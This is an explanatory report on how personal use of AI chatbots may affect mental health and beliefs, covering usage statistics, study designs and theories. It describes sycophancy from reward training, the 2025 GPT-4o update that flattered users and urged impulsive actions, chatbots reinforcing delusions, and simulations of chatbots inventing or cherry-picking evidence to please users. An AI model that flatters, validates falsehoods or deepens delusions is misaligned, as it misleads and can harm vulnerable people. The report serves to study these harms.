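# Mental health harms and changes of belief from everyday personal use of AI chatbots

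## Personal use of chatbots and the harms in question

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, will attempt almost any task a person can describe, from writing computer code to planning a holiday. Some people also talk to them about their feelings, relationships, beliefs, life decisions or sense of self. This report calls such conversations personal use, even if the person first opened the chatbot for another reason.

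The American Psychological Association (2025) noted in a health advisory that developers did not create general-purpose chatbots to deliver mental health care, but that people frequently use them for it. Clinicians, researchers and users' families have since asked whether such use harms some people's mental health, and whether spending many hours a week with a chatbot changes how a person sees the world.

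### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a statistical system that a company trains on vast amounts of text to estimate which words are likely to follow a passage. When a user sends a message, the software passes the model the conversation so far, along with company instructions that the user does not see. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The text that the model continues includes the user's own words, so a person who describes a quarrel with a sister gets an answer based on one side of the quarrel. The basic procedure also does not check whether a sentence is true. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) therefore treats fluent but false statements as an intrinsic property of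 the method, not a malfunction.

The manner of the reply comes mostly from a later stage of training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model respond to many prompts, scores the responses using a mix of measures called reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure correctness or safety, and others measure whether users like the answer. A user who clicks "thumbs up" a few seconds after reading a reply is rating how it felt at that moment, so the score doesn't reflect how the advice worked out a month later. Maurich Novelli and colleagues note that people often prefer replies that validate them to ones that correct them. Training on such ratings therefore tends to make a model warmer and more agreeable. Researchers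 use the term sycophancy for agreement or praise that goes beyond what the facts warrant.

OpenAI ran into this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, a small number of users tried it and seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, then began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI thought the click data had probably amplified the shift in behaviour, in combination with other changes that had each looked beneficial. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

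A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Memory features store notes about the user and add the relevant ones to the model's input. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company post, dates the first such feature in ChatGPT to April 2024, when the software mostly saved details after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. From April 2025, a background process also drew on past chats without any request. In 2026, the company introduced a larger system that updates its notes over time, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one. Depending on the user's subscription plan and region, the system now also draws on files and connected email. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can correct the notes or switch memory off, but the summary they see may leave out some of what the system uses.

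A chatbot's memory spares someone in distress from having to retell their story, but it also carries whatever they said about themselves on a bad night into later conversations. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested several models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 users and found that over-agreement rose most with stored user profiles.

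### From ELIZA to companion apps

People confided in chatbots long before language models existed. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that searched each typed sentence for a keyword and rearranged the user's words by a fixed rule. If a user typed "I am very unhappy these days", it could ask how long they had been very unhappy. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can respond to a remark about a boat ride with "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. Weizenbaum observed that speakers create the sense of being understood themselves, by assuming that the other side has knowledge and purpose. His own secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Replika, released in November 2017, made the artificial confidant a consumer product and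 had more than 40 million users by 2025. Character.AI, where users talk to invented or famous characters, opened to the public in September 2022, and ChatGPT followed that November.

Replika and Character.AI are companion apps, built to act as a friend, partner or character. They use much the same technology as general-purpose chatbots, and the legal boundary between the two is hard to draw. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over repeated interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, not how it is marketed, a general-purpose chatbot with memory could plausibly fall under it. Some users also treat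 general-purpose chatbots as companions. Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite reports of grief-like reactions when Replika removed a companionship feature and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model.

The distinction between companion apps and general-purpose chatbots still matters for research. People who install a companion app are looking for company, and may be lonelier to begin with than people who opened ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet. Applying a result from one group to the other therefore requires further argument.

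### The harms alleged

The most common worry is that chatbots make people lonelier. Time with a chatbot may replace time with friends, and a chatbot that is always available and never tired may make ordinary company seem like hard work. Maurich Novelli and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis to test. They also cite experiments in which chatbot use reduced loneliness in the short term, so it is still unclear whether chatbots increase or reduce loneliness.

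Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort or company so much that the person is distressed without it or neglects other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes a pattern of craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception. Liking a chatbot or using it every day is not enough to count as dependence. Depression is a separate problem, though the same person may have both. A chatbot may worsen depression or anxiety because it never ends the conversation, so a person can go over the same thoughts for hours or put off seeking treatment.

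An AI-associated delusion is a fixed false belief that arose or grew in long chatbot conversations. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. In medicine, psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking, but many of the reported cases involve only delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes people who came to believe that they and the chatbot had discovered fantastical technologies. Blame depends heavily on whether a delusion arose in the conversations or only grew there, and chat logs may not show which happened.

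A chatbot can fail someone in a suicidal crisis by missing the signs, by answering without directing the person to help, or, at worst, by encouraging suicide. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, a guide for clinicians, reports that general-purpose chatbots vary in how they respond and that some responses depart from established principles of suicide prevention. Indirect signs are especially hard to recognize, because a request for information that would be harmless from most people may come from someone in danger.

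The last allegation is that chatbots change what people believe and value. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, class this as an epistemic risk, a category that includes altered opinions, shifted goals and reinforced delusions. They are concerned about gradual influence over many sessions, which is harder to detect than an attempt at manipulation in a single session.

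The evidence for these alleged harms varies in strength. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a literature review, expresses fairly high confidence that human-like cues lead people to disclose more about themselves, and moderate confidence that structured therapy chatbots can relieve depression or distress in the short term. It treats dependence and the displacement of human company as documented in some users or scenarios, but in need of stronger causal evidence from studies that follow people over time. Any harm would also affect some users more than others. A reply that most users would simply find pleasing may strengthen the conviction of a person with paranoid or manic symptoms. Maurich Novelli and colleagues therefore see the chatbot as an amplifier of existing vulnerabilities more than a direct cause of illness.

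### What a change of worldview is

"Worldview" is a loose term for a person's beliefs about how things are, their values, and their picture of themselves and other people. Psychologists measure these separately. For instance, a questionnaire on basic values may ask how much someone cares about openness to change, while a belief study may ask how certain they are, from 0 to 100, that a particular claim is true.

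A change in any of these need not be a harm. People read books and talk to friends partly to change their minds, and if someone gives up a conspiracy theory after talking with a chatbot, most observers would call that an improvement. Calling a change harmful requires a further reason: the new belief is false, flattery rather than reasoning produced it, the person's life gets worse, or the person would reject the change if they saw how it came about. One of these can apply without the others. For example, a person can reach a true belief through flattery, or be led by honest argument to a conclusion that makes them miserable. Changes in values are even harder to judge, because there is often no agreed fact to check them against.

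Mitchell and colleagues point out that people's goals and outlook also shift over months for reasons unrelated to software, so a before-and-after comparison of chatbot users is not enough to show that chatbots caused a change. Some effects might matter only in aggregate. If a few systems nudge hundreds of millions of people slightly in the same direction, opinions could converge even if no single user is harmed much.

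### Rare harms among very many users

OpenAI has reported that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, a figure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. That makes 0.15% about 1.35 million people, so a harm that is very unlikely for any given user can still affect many people.

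With so many users, some people will develop psychosis by coincidence during a period when they use chatbots. If, for illustration, one person in 5,000 has a first episode of psychosis each year, with or without a chatbot, there would be 180,000 new cases a year among 900 million users even if chatbots had no effect. Showing that chatbots cause psychosis would require finding more cases among users than would have occurred anyway.

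Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time or during a given period. Estimating it requires a count of cases and the size of the population they come from. *Delusions and Harms* analysed 185 accounts from people who had chosen to report a harm, and stated that the study could not estimate prevalence or determine the chatbot's causal role. Estimates also depend on what is counted and over what period. OpenAI's figure for attachment is 0.15% of weekly users but 0.03% of messages, and the share of people affected at some point in a year could be well above the weekly share if different people are affected each week.

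Rarity also means that even a small error rate can produce more false positives than true ones. If 1,000 of a million users have some condition, an automatic detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else will flag 900 people correctly and about 2,000 by mistake.

### Reading the evidence

Suppose a survey finds a correlation between heavy chatbot use and loneliness, meaning that heavy users are lonelier than other people. The chatbot may have made them lonely, lonely people may turn to chatbots, or something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new town, may have led to both. Surveying the same people again some months later helps establish which came first, but it does not rule out a separate cause of both.

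Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Recently divorced people, for example, will be spread across both groups. If a later difference between the groups is too large to attribute to chance, it is an effect of the assignment.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports | That a harm may exist, and how it unfolded | No known population to divide by; no view of what would have happened otherwise |
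| Chat logs and company records | What people and chatbots actually wrote, sometimes on a very large scale | Little about life outside the chat; companies control most of the data |
| Survey at one time | How common a use or complaint is, if the sample is representative | Cannot separate cause from consequence |
| Survey that follows the same people | Which change came first | Other events may explain both changes |
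| Randomised trial | The average effect of what researchers assigned | Usually lasts only weeks; people drop out, or act differently when observed |
| Simulation, with a language model playing the user | How a chatbot responds in situations too dangerous to try on people | The simulated user may not behave like a person |

In trials, some people assigned to chat every day stop after a week, and some in the comparison group use ChatGPT anyway. Comparing only those who followed the instructions would lose the benefit of random assignment, because people who persist probably differ from people who give up. Researchers therefore usually estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as randomly assigned, whatever people then did. It tends to understate the effect of use itself. For example, if 60% of the chatbot group use the chatbot, nobody in the other group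 does, and use raises loneliness by 0.2 units in those who take it up, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.12 units.

Such results are commonly reported in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. On a loneliness questionnaire with an SD of 10 points, an effect of 0.2 SD is 2 points. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it, a change few people would notice in a friend.

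However, very different situations can produce the same average. A rise of 0.05 SD might mean that everybody became very slightly lonelier, or that one person in a hundred became severely lonelier, by 5 SD, while the rest didn't change. Trials are poorly suited to detecting harm concentrated in so few people. If a chatbot caused a severe reaction in 0.15% of users, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have an average of 1.5 such reactions, and roughly a one-in-five chance of having none.

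## How many people use chatbots for personal matters

How many people a rare harm could affect depends on how many talk to chatbots about personal matters. Companies often announce how many users they have but publish much less about what those users discuss. Estimates of personal use therefore come from surveys and a few studies of company records, and the percentages differ widely.

### User totals

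ChatGPT has the largest published count of weekly users. It had 900 million in late February 2026, and on 31 July OpenAI announced more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The July figure covered all of the company's products, including its programming agent Codex. ChatGPT itself passed 1 billion weekly users in August, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. By late September OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion.

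Adam Fry, who heads OpenAI's consumer products, repeated that figure in an interview with the publication Big Technology on 2 November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). He said weekly users were growing by about 100 million every 30 days. At that rate, the total would have risen noticeably in the five weeks after OpenAI's September announcement, so the November figure may already have been out of date.

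These totals count accounts and browsers rather than people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and two universities, explains the method. OpenAI identifies people who log in by their email address, so someone with separate home and work accounts counts twice. It identifies people who don't log in by a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser, so they count twice if they clear their cookies or use a phone and a laptop in the same week. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and that nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents.

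Rival companies mostly report monthly users, a looser measure that counts anyone who opens the app at least once in a month. In October 2026 the chief executive of Google's parent company said that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives this as a monthly figure. The other figures below come from The News in Data.

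| Product | Users | Period | Date | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | Monthly | May 2026 | Sensor Tower (estimate) |
| Gemini | 1 billion | Monthly | October 2026 | Google |
| Gemini | 662 million | Monthly | May 2026 | Sensor Tower (estimate) |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Monthly | May 2025 | Meta |
| Claude | 245 million | Monthly | May 2026 | Sensor Tower (estimate) |
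| Grok | 117 million | Monthly | March 2026 | SpaceX |

Sensor Tower, a market research firm, applies one method to every app. Google announced 900 million monthly Gemini users, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million for the month of the announcement, so a company's own total can be more than a third higher than an outside estimate. Gemini and Meta AI are also built into products people already had, such as Android phones and WhatsApp, and some of their users may have done little more than tap a button. Adding the rows would count many people several times, since someone may use ChatGPT at home and Gemini on their phone. Even allowing generously for duplicates, around a billion people plausibly use a chatbot in a given week.

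### What people send to ChatGPT and Claude

Chatterji and colleagues provide the most detailed public account of what people write to ChatGPT. They randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, then a language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted each message into one of 24 categories without any researcher reading it. The model received up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear without the request before it. The team tested this method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share, and found that its classifications correlated highly with those of human readers.

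"Relationships and personal reflection", the category closest to personal use, accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. About three-quarters of messages fell under practical guidance, information or writing. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, while the total number of messages grew almost sixfold.

In July 2025 people sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. The 1.9% that were personal come to about 340 million a week, or nearly 50 million a day. Games and role-play would add about 70 million a week. These estimates apply the average share over 13 months to traffic at the end of that period, so they would be too low if the personal share was rising. If the share and the number of messages per user have stayed the same since then, 1.2 billion weekly users would now send around 590 million personal messages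 a week. Either may have changed, and messages per user had been growing in every group the researchers followed.

The 1.9% is also a narrow measure of personal use, and may miss some of the conversations that matter most for mental health, because each message could go into only one category. A request for help with an apology to a brother could count as "personal writing or communication", and a question about sleeping badly after a divorce could count as "health, fitness, beauty, or self-care". How-to advice, a separate category that made up 8.5% of messages, may include advice on how to handle a difficult parent.

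The sample excluded users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages, people who were not logged in, and deleted conversations. Someone who has confided something painful has a reason to delete the conversation or keep it out of training data, so these exclusions probably lower the measured share of personal messages by an unknown amount.

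The study also sorted messages by what the user wanted. It labelled 49% as asking for information or advice, 40% as asking ChatGPT to do a task, and 11% as "expressing", where the user shared views or feelings without requesting anything. Expressing grew from just under 8% of messages in July 2024 to 13.8% in late June 2025. This growth may not reflect more confiding, because a "thank you" would also fit the definition, while a plea for advice about a failing marriage would count as asking. OpenAI still publishes usage data with the same three labels, and its newer data extend to messages from September 2026.

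Chatterji and colleagues also looked for signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. For the topic they call self-expression, which combines personal reflection with chitchat and games, good reactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one, compared with 2.7 to one for technical help. People evidently like these conversations at the time, but their immediate reactions can't show whether the conversations did them any good. It may also be easier to tell when code has failed than when advice has.

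Anthropic published a comparable study of Claude in June 2025. The company used an automated tool to search about 4.5 million conversations from free and individual paid accounts for what it called affective conversations, which are driven by a person's emotional or psychological needs. These included relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual role-play. They made up 2.9% of all the conversations searched, or about 131,000. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

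The Claude figure looks close to OpenAI's 1.9%, but Anthropic counted whole conversations and OpenAI counted messages. If personal conversations run longer than others, their share of messages will exceed their share of conversations. The definitions also differ, which can change the result considerably. In a 2026 study, for example, Anthropic estimated that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of Claude conversations. Anthropic also observed in the 2025 study that long counselling or coaching conversations sometimes turned into companionship, although the person had not come for that.

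### Messages, posts and people

A much-quoted ranking in a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article by Marc Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI, which seems to contradict the company records. According to Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, Zao-Sanders described the online material behind the ranking as mostly posts from Reddit forums. Belshaw adds that Reddit's users tend to be young and male, and that an earlier presentation of the work did not include a methodology. Chatterji and colleagues argue that collecting and labelling such posts by hand probably produced an unrepresentative picture.

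What people choose to post affects a count of forum posts at least as much as who posts. Someone who talked through a bereavement with ChatGPT is more likely to write about it than someone who asked it to shorten an email. A count of posts therefore favours uses that people find surprising or moving, and it can rank therapy first even if therapy is a small part of what people do with chatbots. Forum posts are still good evidence that such use exists and that it matters to the people who write about it.

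The company records show that most messages to ChatGPT are not about therapy or companionship, but this doesn't mean that few people use it for those purposes. For example, a student might send 60 messages about homework one evening and four about a breakup later that week. About 6% of these messages are personal, but the student still uses ChatGPT for personal matters.

The 1.9% of messages that were personal could have come from many users or few, depending on how many each person sent. In July 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and received 340 million personal messages a week. If everyone who sent personal messages sent two a week, they would number 170 million, or 24% of users. At ten messages each, they would number 34 million, or about 5%. At 50 each, they would number fewer than 7 million, or 1%.

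These cases differ greatly in what they mean for mental health. In the first, a quarter of users occasionally ask about a friend or a worry. In the last, a much smaller group talks to ChatGPT about personal matters many times a week, and emotional dependence would be a more serious concern. The real distribution is probably uneven, with many occasional users and a few very frequent ones, but it can't be worked out from the average.

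### What surveys find

The UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people, a sample chosen to match the census, on whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. It found that 33% had done so in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use took place on general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps.

The daily figure represents about 80 respondents. For a simple random sample the size of the full survey, the margin of error would be slightly under one percentage point either way, so the true figure could be 3% or 5%. Four percent of the roughly 55 million UK adults would be about 2.2 million people. A sample that matches the census on characteristics such as age and sex may still not match the population in how much people use technology, and people who agree to answer a survey about AI may use it more than others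 do.

The survey's wording probably matters more than its sampling. "Social interaction" could include a few minutes of joking with a chatbot, and the 33% would include someone who did that only once, eleven months ago. The 33% therefore measures how many people have tried some social or emotional use. The 8% and 4% are closer to measures of regular use, though not necessarily of dependence.

The survey and the message data need not conflict, despite the gap between 33% and 1.9%. If, for illustration, 8% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in July 2025 used it for personal matters in a given week, that would be 56 million people. The 340 million messages would then come to about six each, which is plausible for a short conversation about a bad day. This check is rough because it applies a percentage of the British population to ChatGPT users worldwide.

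The ChatGPT study excluded users who gave an age under 18. In a Pew Research Center survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, published in February 2026, 12% said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. More than half had used them to look up information or to get help with schoolwork. The 12% is well below the British 33%, but this is weak evidence of a difference between the countries or age groups, because Pew asked about support and conversation separately, whereas the British question combined several kinds of use. Some teenagers may also not count talking to a chatbot about a friend as emotional support, or may prefer not to mention it.

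### Who the personal users are

People aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the ChatGPT messages from adults who had told OpenAI their age. Many messages therefore come from people at an age when first relationships, first jobs and moves away from home are common. Only 23% of their messages concerned work, and the share was even lower, at 16%, among users aged 66 or over. The rest include homework, recipes and travel plans as well as personal matters, so these figures do not establish that young people confide in ChatGPT more than others do.

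Women were a minority of ChatGPT's early users but no longer are. OpenAI's researchers estimate gender from first names, excluding ambiguous ones. The share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) still puts it at over half. Chatterji and colleagues found that these users were relatively more likely to send messages about writing and practical guidance, while users with typically masculine names were relatively more likely to seek technical help, information and images. Practical guidance includes health and self-care, so some of this difference may reflect personal use.

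By May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. British and American surveys do not represent users in poorer countries. Where therapy is unaffordable or far away, people who turn to a chatbot may not be giving up any other care. Where families expect to handle distress in private, people may confide in a chatbot more readily or admit it less often. Either difference could change how common personal use is and how it affects people.

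In Anthropic's 2025 study, people's personal conversations with Claude covered career decisions, relationship troubles, persistent loneliness, and questions about existence, consciousness and meaning. OpenAI's 1.9% figure combines relationships and personal reflection, so it does not separate questions about a partner's text message from questions about what kind of person one is.

Conversations that could change someone's beliefs are even harder to count, because many do not look personal. Asking whether a vaccine is safe or whether a politician lied would probably count as seeking information, a category that grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025. Fry said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled about a fifth as many search-type queries as Google. A person could get much of their view of the world from such answers without telling the chatbot how they feel.

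## Theories of how conversation changes mood, attachment and belief

A person who tells ChatGPT about a difficult marriage every evening for a month might end up feeling better, worse or much the same. There are plausible reasons to expect each result, most of them from older research on friendship, addiction and how people weigh evidence.

### Mood: support and rumination

Putting a worry into words can help because a person has to decide what the problem is before explaining it. Someone who feels a vague dread may realize that they are worried about an unpaid bill. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) call this the support mechanism in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the plan for a trial with 10,000 adults in France. They suggest that daily personal conversations with a chatbot could help people structure their reflection and express their concerns. If so, people who have such conversations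 should become happier, more satisfied with their lives, less lonely and less depressed.

A theory based on rumination predicts the reverse. Rumination means going over a problem and the feelings it causes without getting closer to a solution. When friends do this together, psychologists call it co-rumination. According to *Stop talking about it already!*, a study of conversations about COVID-19, co-rumination raises the risk of depression and anxiety in adolescents and young adults, even though the friends validate each other and feel closer. *Online support seeking, co-rumination, and mental health in adolescent girls* describes a two-week diary study of students with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Those most prone to co-rumination had more depressive symptoms on days when they talked more about problems, although a bad day could also have prompted the talk.

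A chatbot will keep discussing the same text message long after a friend would have got tired or changed the subject. This matters particularly for anxious people who repeatedly ask for reassurance. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, a case report, notes that reassurance relieves distress in the short term but reinforces it in the long term.

Relief right after a conversation therefore fits both theories, and so does a strong wish to keep the chatbot. Fréget and colleagues expect that people might demand more money to give it up for a week even if their well-being has not improved. To tell the theories apart, researchers need to measure mood weeks later and, ideally, find out whether the conversations moved on to solutions.

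### Company: complement and substitute

A chatbot can complement human company or substitute for it. Someone who has calmed down and rehearsed an apology with a chatbot may find it easier to call their brother, or they may talk to the chatbot because that is easier than calling him. Fréget and colleagues plan to distinguish the two effects by asking how many lunches and dinners people ate alone in the past week and how often they met friends or relatives. These counts are a useful check on questions about loneliness, since a person could feel less lonely while seeing fewer people.

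Chatbots may also take the user's side in conflicts. A person who hears from a chatbot every evening that their partner is being unreasonable may become less willing to make up, even if the chatbot takes no time away from the relationship.

Maurich Novelli and colleagues argue that the effects depend on whether people treat a chatbot as a tool or a companion. Designers give chatbots warmth and personality, and people readily attribute feelings to anything that behaves socially. Users then confide in a system that produces empathetic language but has nothing at stake. Friends have limited patience and their own needs, so friendship involves giving as well as receiving. Psychotherapists also offer acceptance, but they combine it with goals, boundaries and professional responsibility. Acceptance alone may leave harmful ideas unchallenged.

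Asymmetric coregulation is the hypothesis that a chatbot could make ordinary company seem like hard work. It starts from social baseline theory, which holds that the human brain treats the presence of other people as normal and relies on it to manage threat and effort. Under the hypothesis, the brain might adjust to a chatbot's company instead. Such a change would be a more lasting harm than lost time, because a person who stopped using the chatbot could get their evenings back but might still find people more tiring and avoid them.

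Maurich Novelli and colleagues conclude that chatbots should serve as tools that support human relationships and care. Some of the research they cite complicates this argument. In one set of experiments, people often rated AI replies as more empathic than human ones but generally still chose to receive empathy from a person, so a chatbot may not easily displace an available friend. The researchers also accept that harmful patterns can begin in purely practical use, so presenting a chatbot as a tool would not necessarily prevent them.

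### Wanting that outlasts liking

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but not always. A gambler, for example, may feel driven to keep playing while enjoying it less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to relationship-seeking chatbots, which invite a bond through behaviour such as simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest.

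The theory is that such behaviour appeals to people at first but less with repetition, while their desire for the chatbot's company persists or grows. It predicts that people will rate their conversations as less enjoyable over time but feel sadder when they end and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues found signs of this pattern in a month-long trial.

Excitement also fades in good marriages, so its fading is not a bad sign in itself. Kirk and colleagues therefore also ask whether people feel better understood as attachment grows, and whether their well-being improves. If neither happens, the person wants something that is doing them little good. In mild cases, they may lose only time they would have spent on sleep, exercise or friends.

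The theory also suggests why companies might build such chatbots without intending to create dependence. Relationship-seeking behaviour appeals to users most in early conversations, so training on their immediate reactions would favour it.

### How a belief could grow in conversation

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that a user and a chatbot can strengthen each other's claims. Two of the team describe seeing similar dynamics in their own patients with emerging psychosis or mania. Three of the team work at Microsoft or Google DeepMind.

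Suppose a woman tells a chatbot she suspects her colleagues are excluding her. The chatbot, which was trained partly on ratings from people who like agreement, treats the suspicion as reasonable. Because of confirmation bias, she gives extra weight to a reply that fits what she already thinks, and the fluent wording makes it seem like an informed outside opinion. She sounds more certain in her next message. The conversation now contains both her certainty and the chatbot's agreement, which makes the chatbot more likely to agree again. If she doubts a reply, the chatbot may give way too easily, because models tend to overcorrect when challenged. The same process could strengthen her belief that the chatbot is a friend who understands her, which would make its agreement more persuasive.

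To test the idea, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a user while another played the chatbot. The simulated users had varying levels of paranoia, and each began by saying that their team had not invited them to lunch. The researchers gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A separate copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

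In 300 ten-turn conversations, more paranoid chatbot messages predicted more paranoid replies from users, with a regression coefficient of 0.374. More paranoid user messages also predicted more paranoid chatbot replies, with a coefficient of 0.450. The analysis controlled for how paranoid each side had already been.

This shows that the loop can occur between two language models. It is weak evidence about people, because a model playing a worried employee has no information beyond the conversation, whereas a real employee can ask a colleague about the lunch. The researchers had also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. They call many aspects of their proposal speculative and do not know how common the process is.

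*Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that one person passes to someone close to them. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot is not insane, so the comparison may be more figurative than accurate. Dohnány and colleagues make no strong claims about whether chatbots have beliefs. The feedback loop they describe can occur without them, as long as the chatbot's replies depend on what the user has written.

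### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how far such a loop could shift someone's belief. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that he has discovered a new law of physics. He tells a chatbot, which agrees that he may be right.

How much this should move him depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the reply would be if the idea were true, divided by how probable it would be if the idea were false. Suppose he assumes that the chatbot would agree with 60% of true ideas and 40% of false ones. The ratio is then 1.5, which is fairly weak evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, tells him to multiply his odds by 1.5. If he treats every further agreeing reply as independent evidence of the same strength, his odds after *n* replies are:

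odds = (1/9) × 1.5ⁿ

His confidence rises to 14% after one reply, 46% after five and about 86% after ten. But if the chatbot would have agreed with him whether or not the idea was true, its replies are no evidence for the idea, so the correct ratio is 1 and his confidence should still be 10%.

A chatbot's repeated support is easier to mistake for independent evidence than a friend's repeated opinion, because each reply may contain a new argument or example. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues more generally that if a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world, the user grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. This can happen even to someone with no confirmation bias.

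### Flattery and the ideal reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. She starts out undecided on a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot draws two pieces of data and reports one. Sometimes it reports whatever best supports her opinion, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. She assumes it always picks at random and tells the truth.

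The team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when the chatbot flattered her in only 10% of rounds, and it happened in half of all conversations when the chatbot flattered her in every round. The simulated chatbot reinforced whichever answer she leaned towards rather than promoting a particular one, so in other runs she became just as certain of the truth.

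The researchers then tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem, but it could still mislead the user by choosing which truths to report. Warning her that the chatbot might flatter her also helped, and she quickly detected one that flattered her most of the time. But moderate flattery still misled her more often than an impartial chatbot would have. Some risk remained even with both remedies, apparently because selective truths are harder to detect than made-up claims.

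Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist flattery. But this user gets information only from the chatbot and starts out undecided. Real people can ask someone else, and few are undecided about whether they live in a simulated universe. A stronger initial belief in the truth also made spirals into false belief rarer in the model. The simulations therefore show that flattery can mislead someone who is neither foolish nor ill, but not how often it does.

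### Evidence from chat logs

A rival explanation is that the chatbot merely echoes a delusion that would have grown anyway. Radio and television have long supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared the two explanations using 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions. A language model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. The researchers then fitted one statistical model in which the chatbot's messages could influence the user's later ones, and another without that influence.

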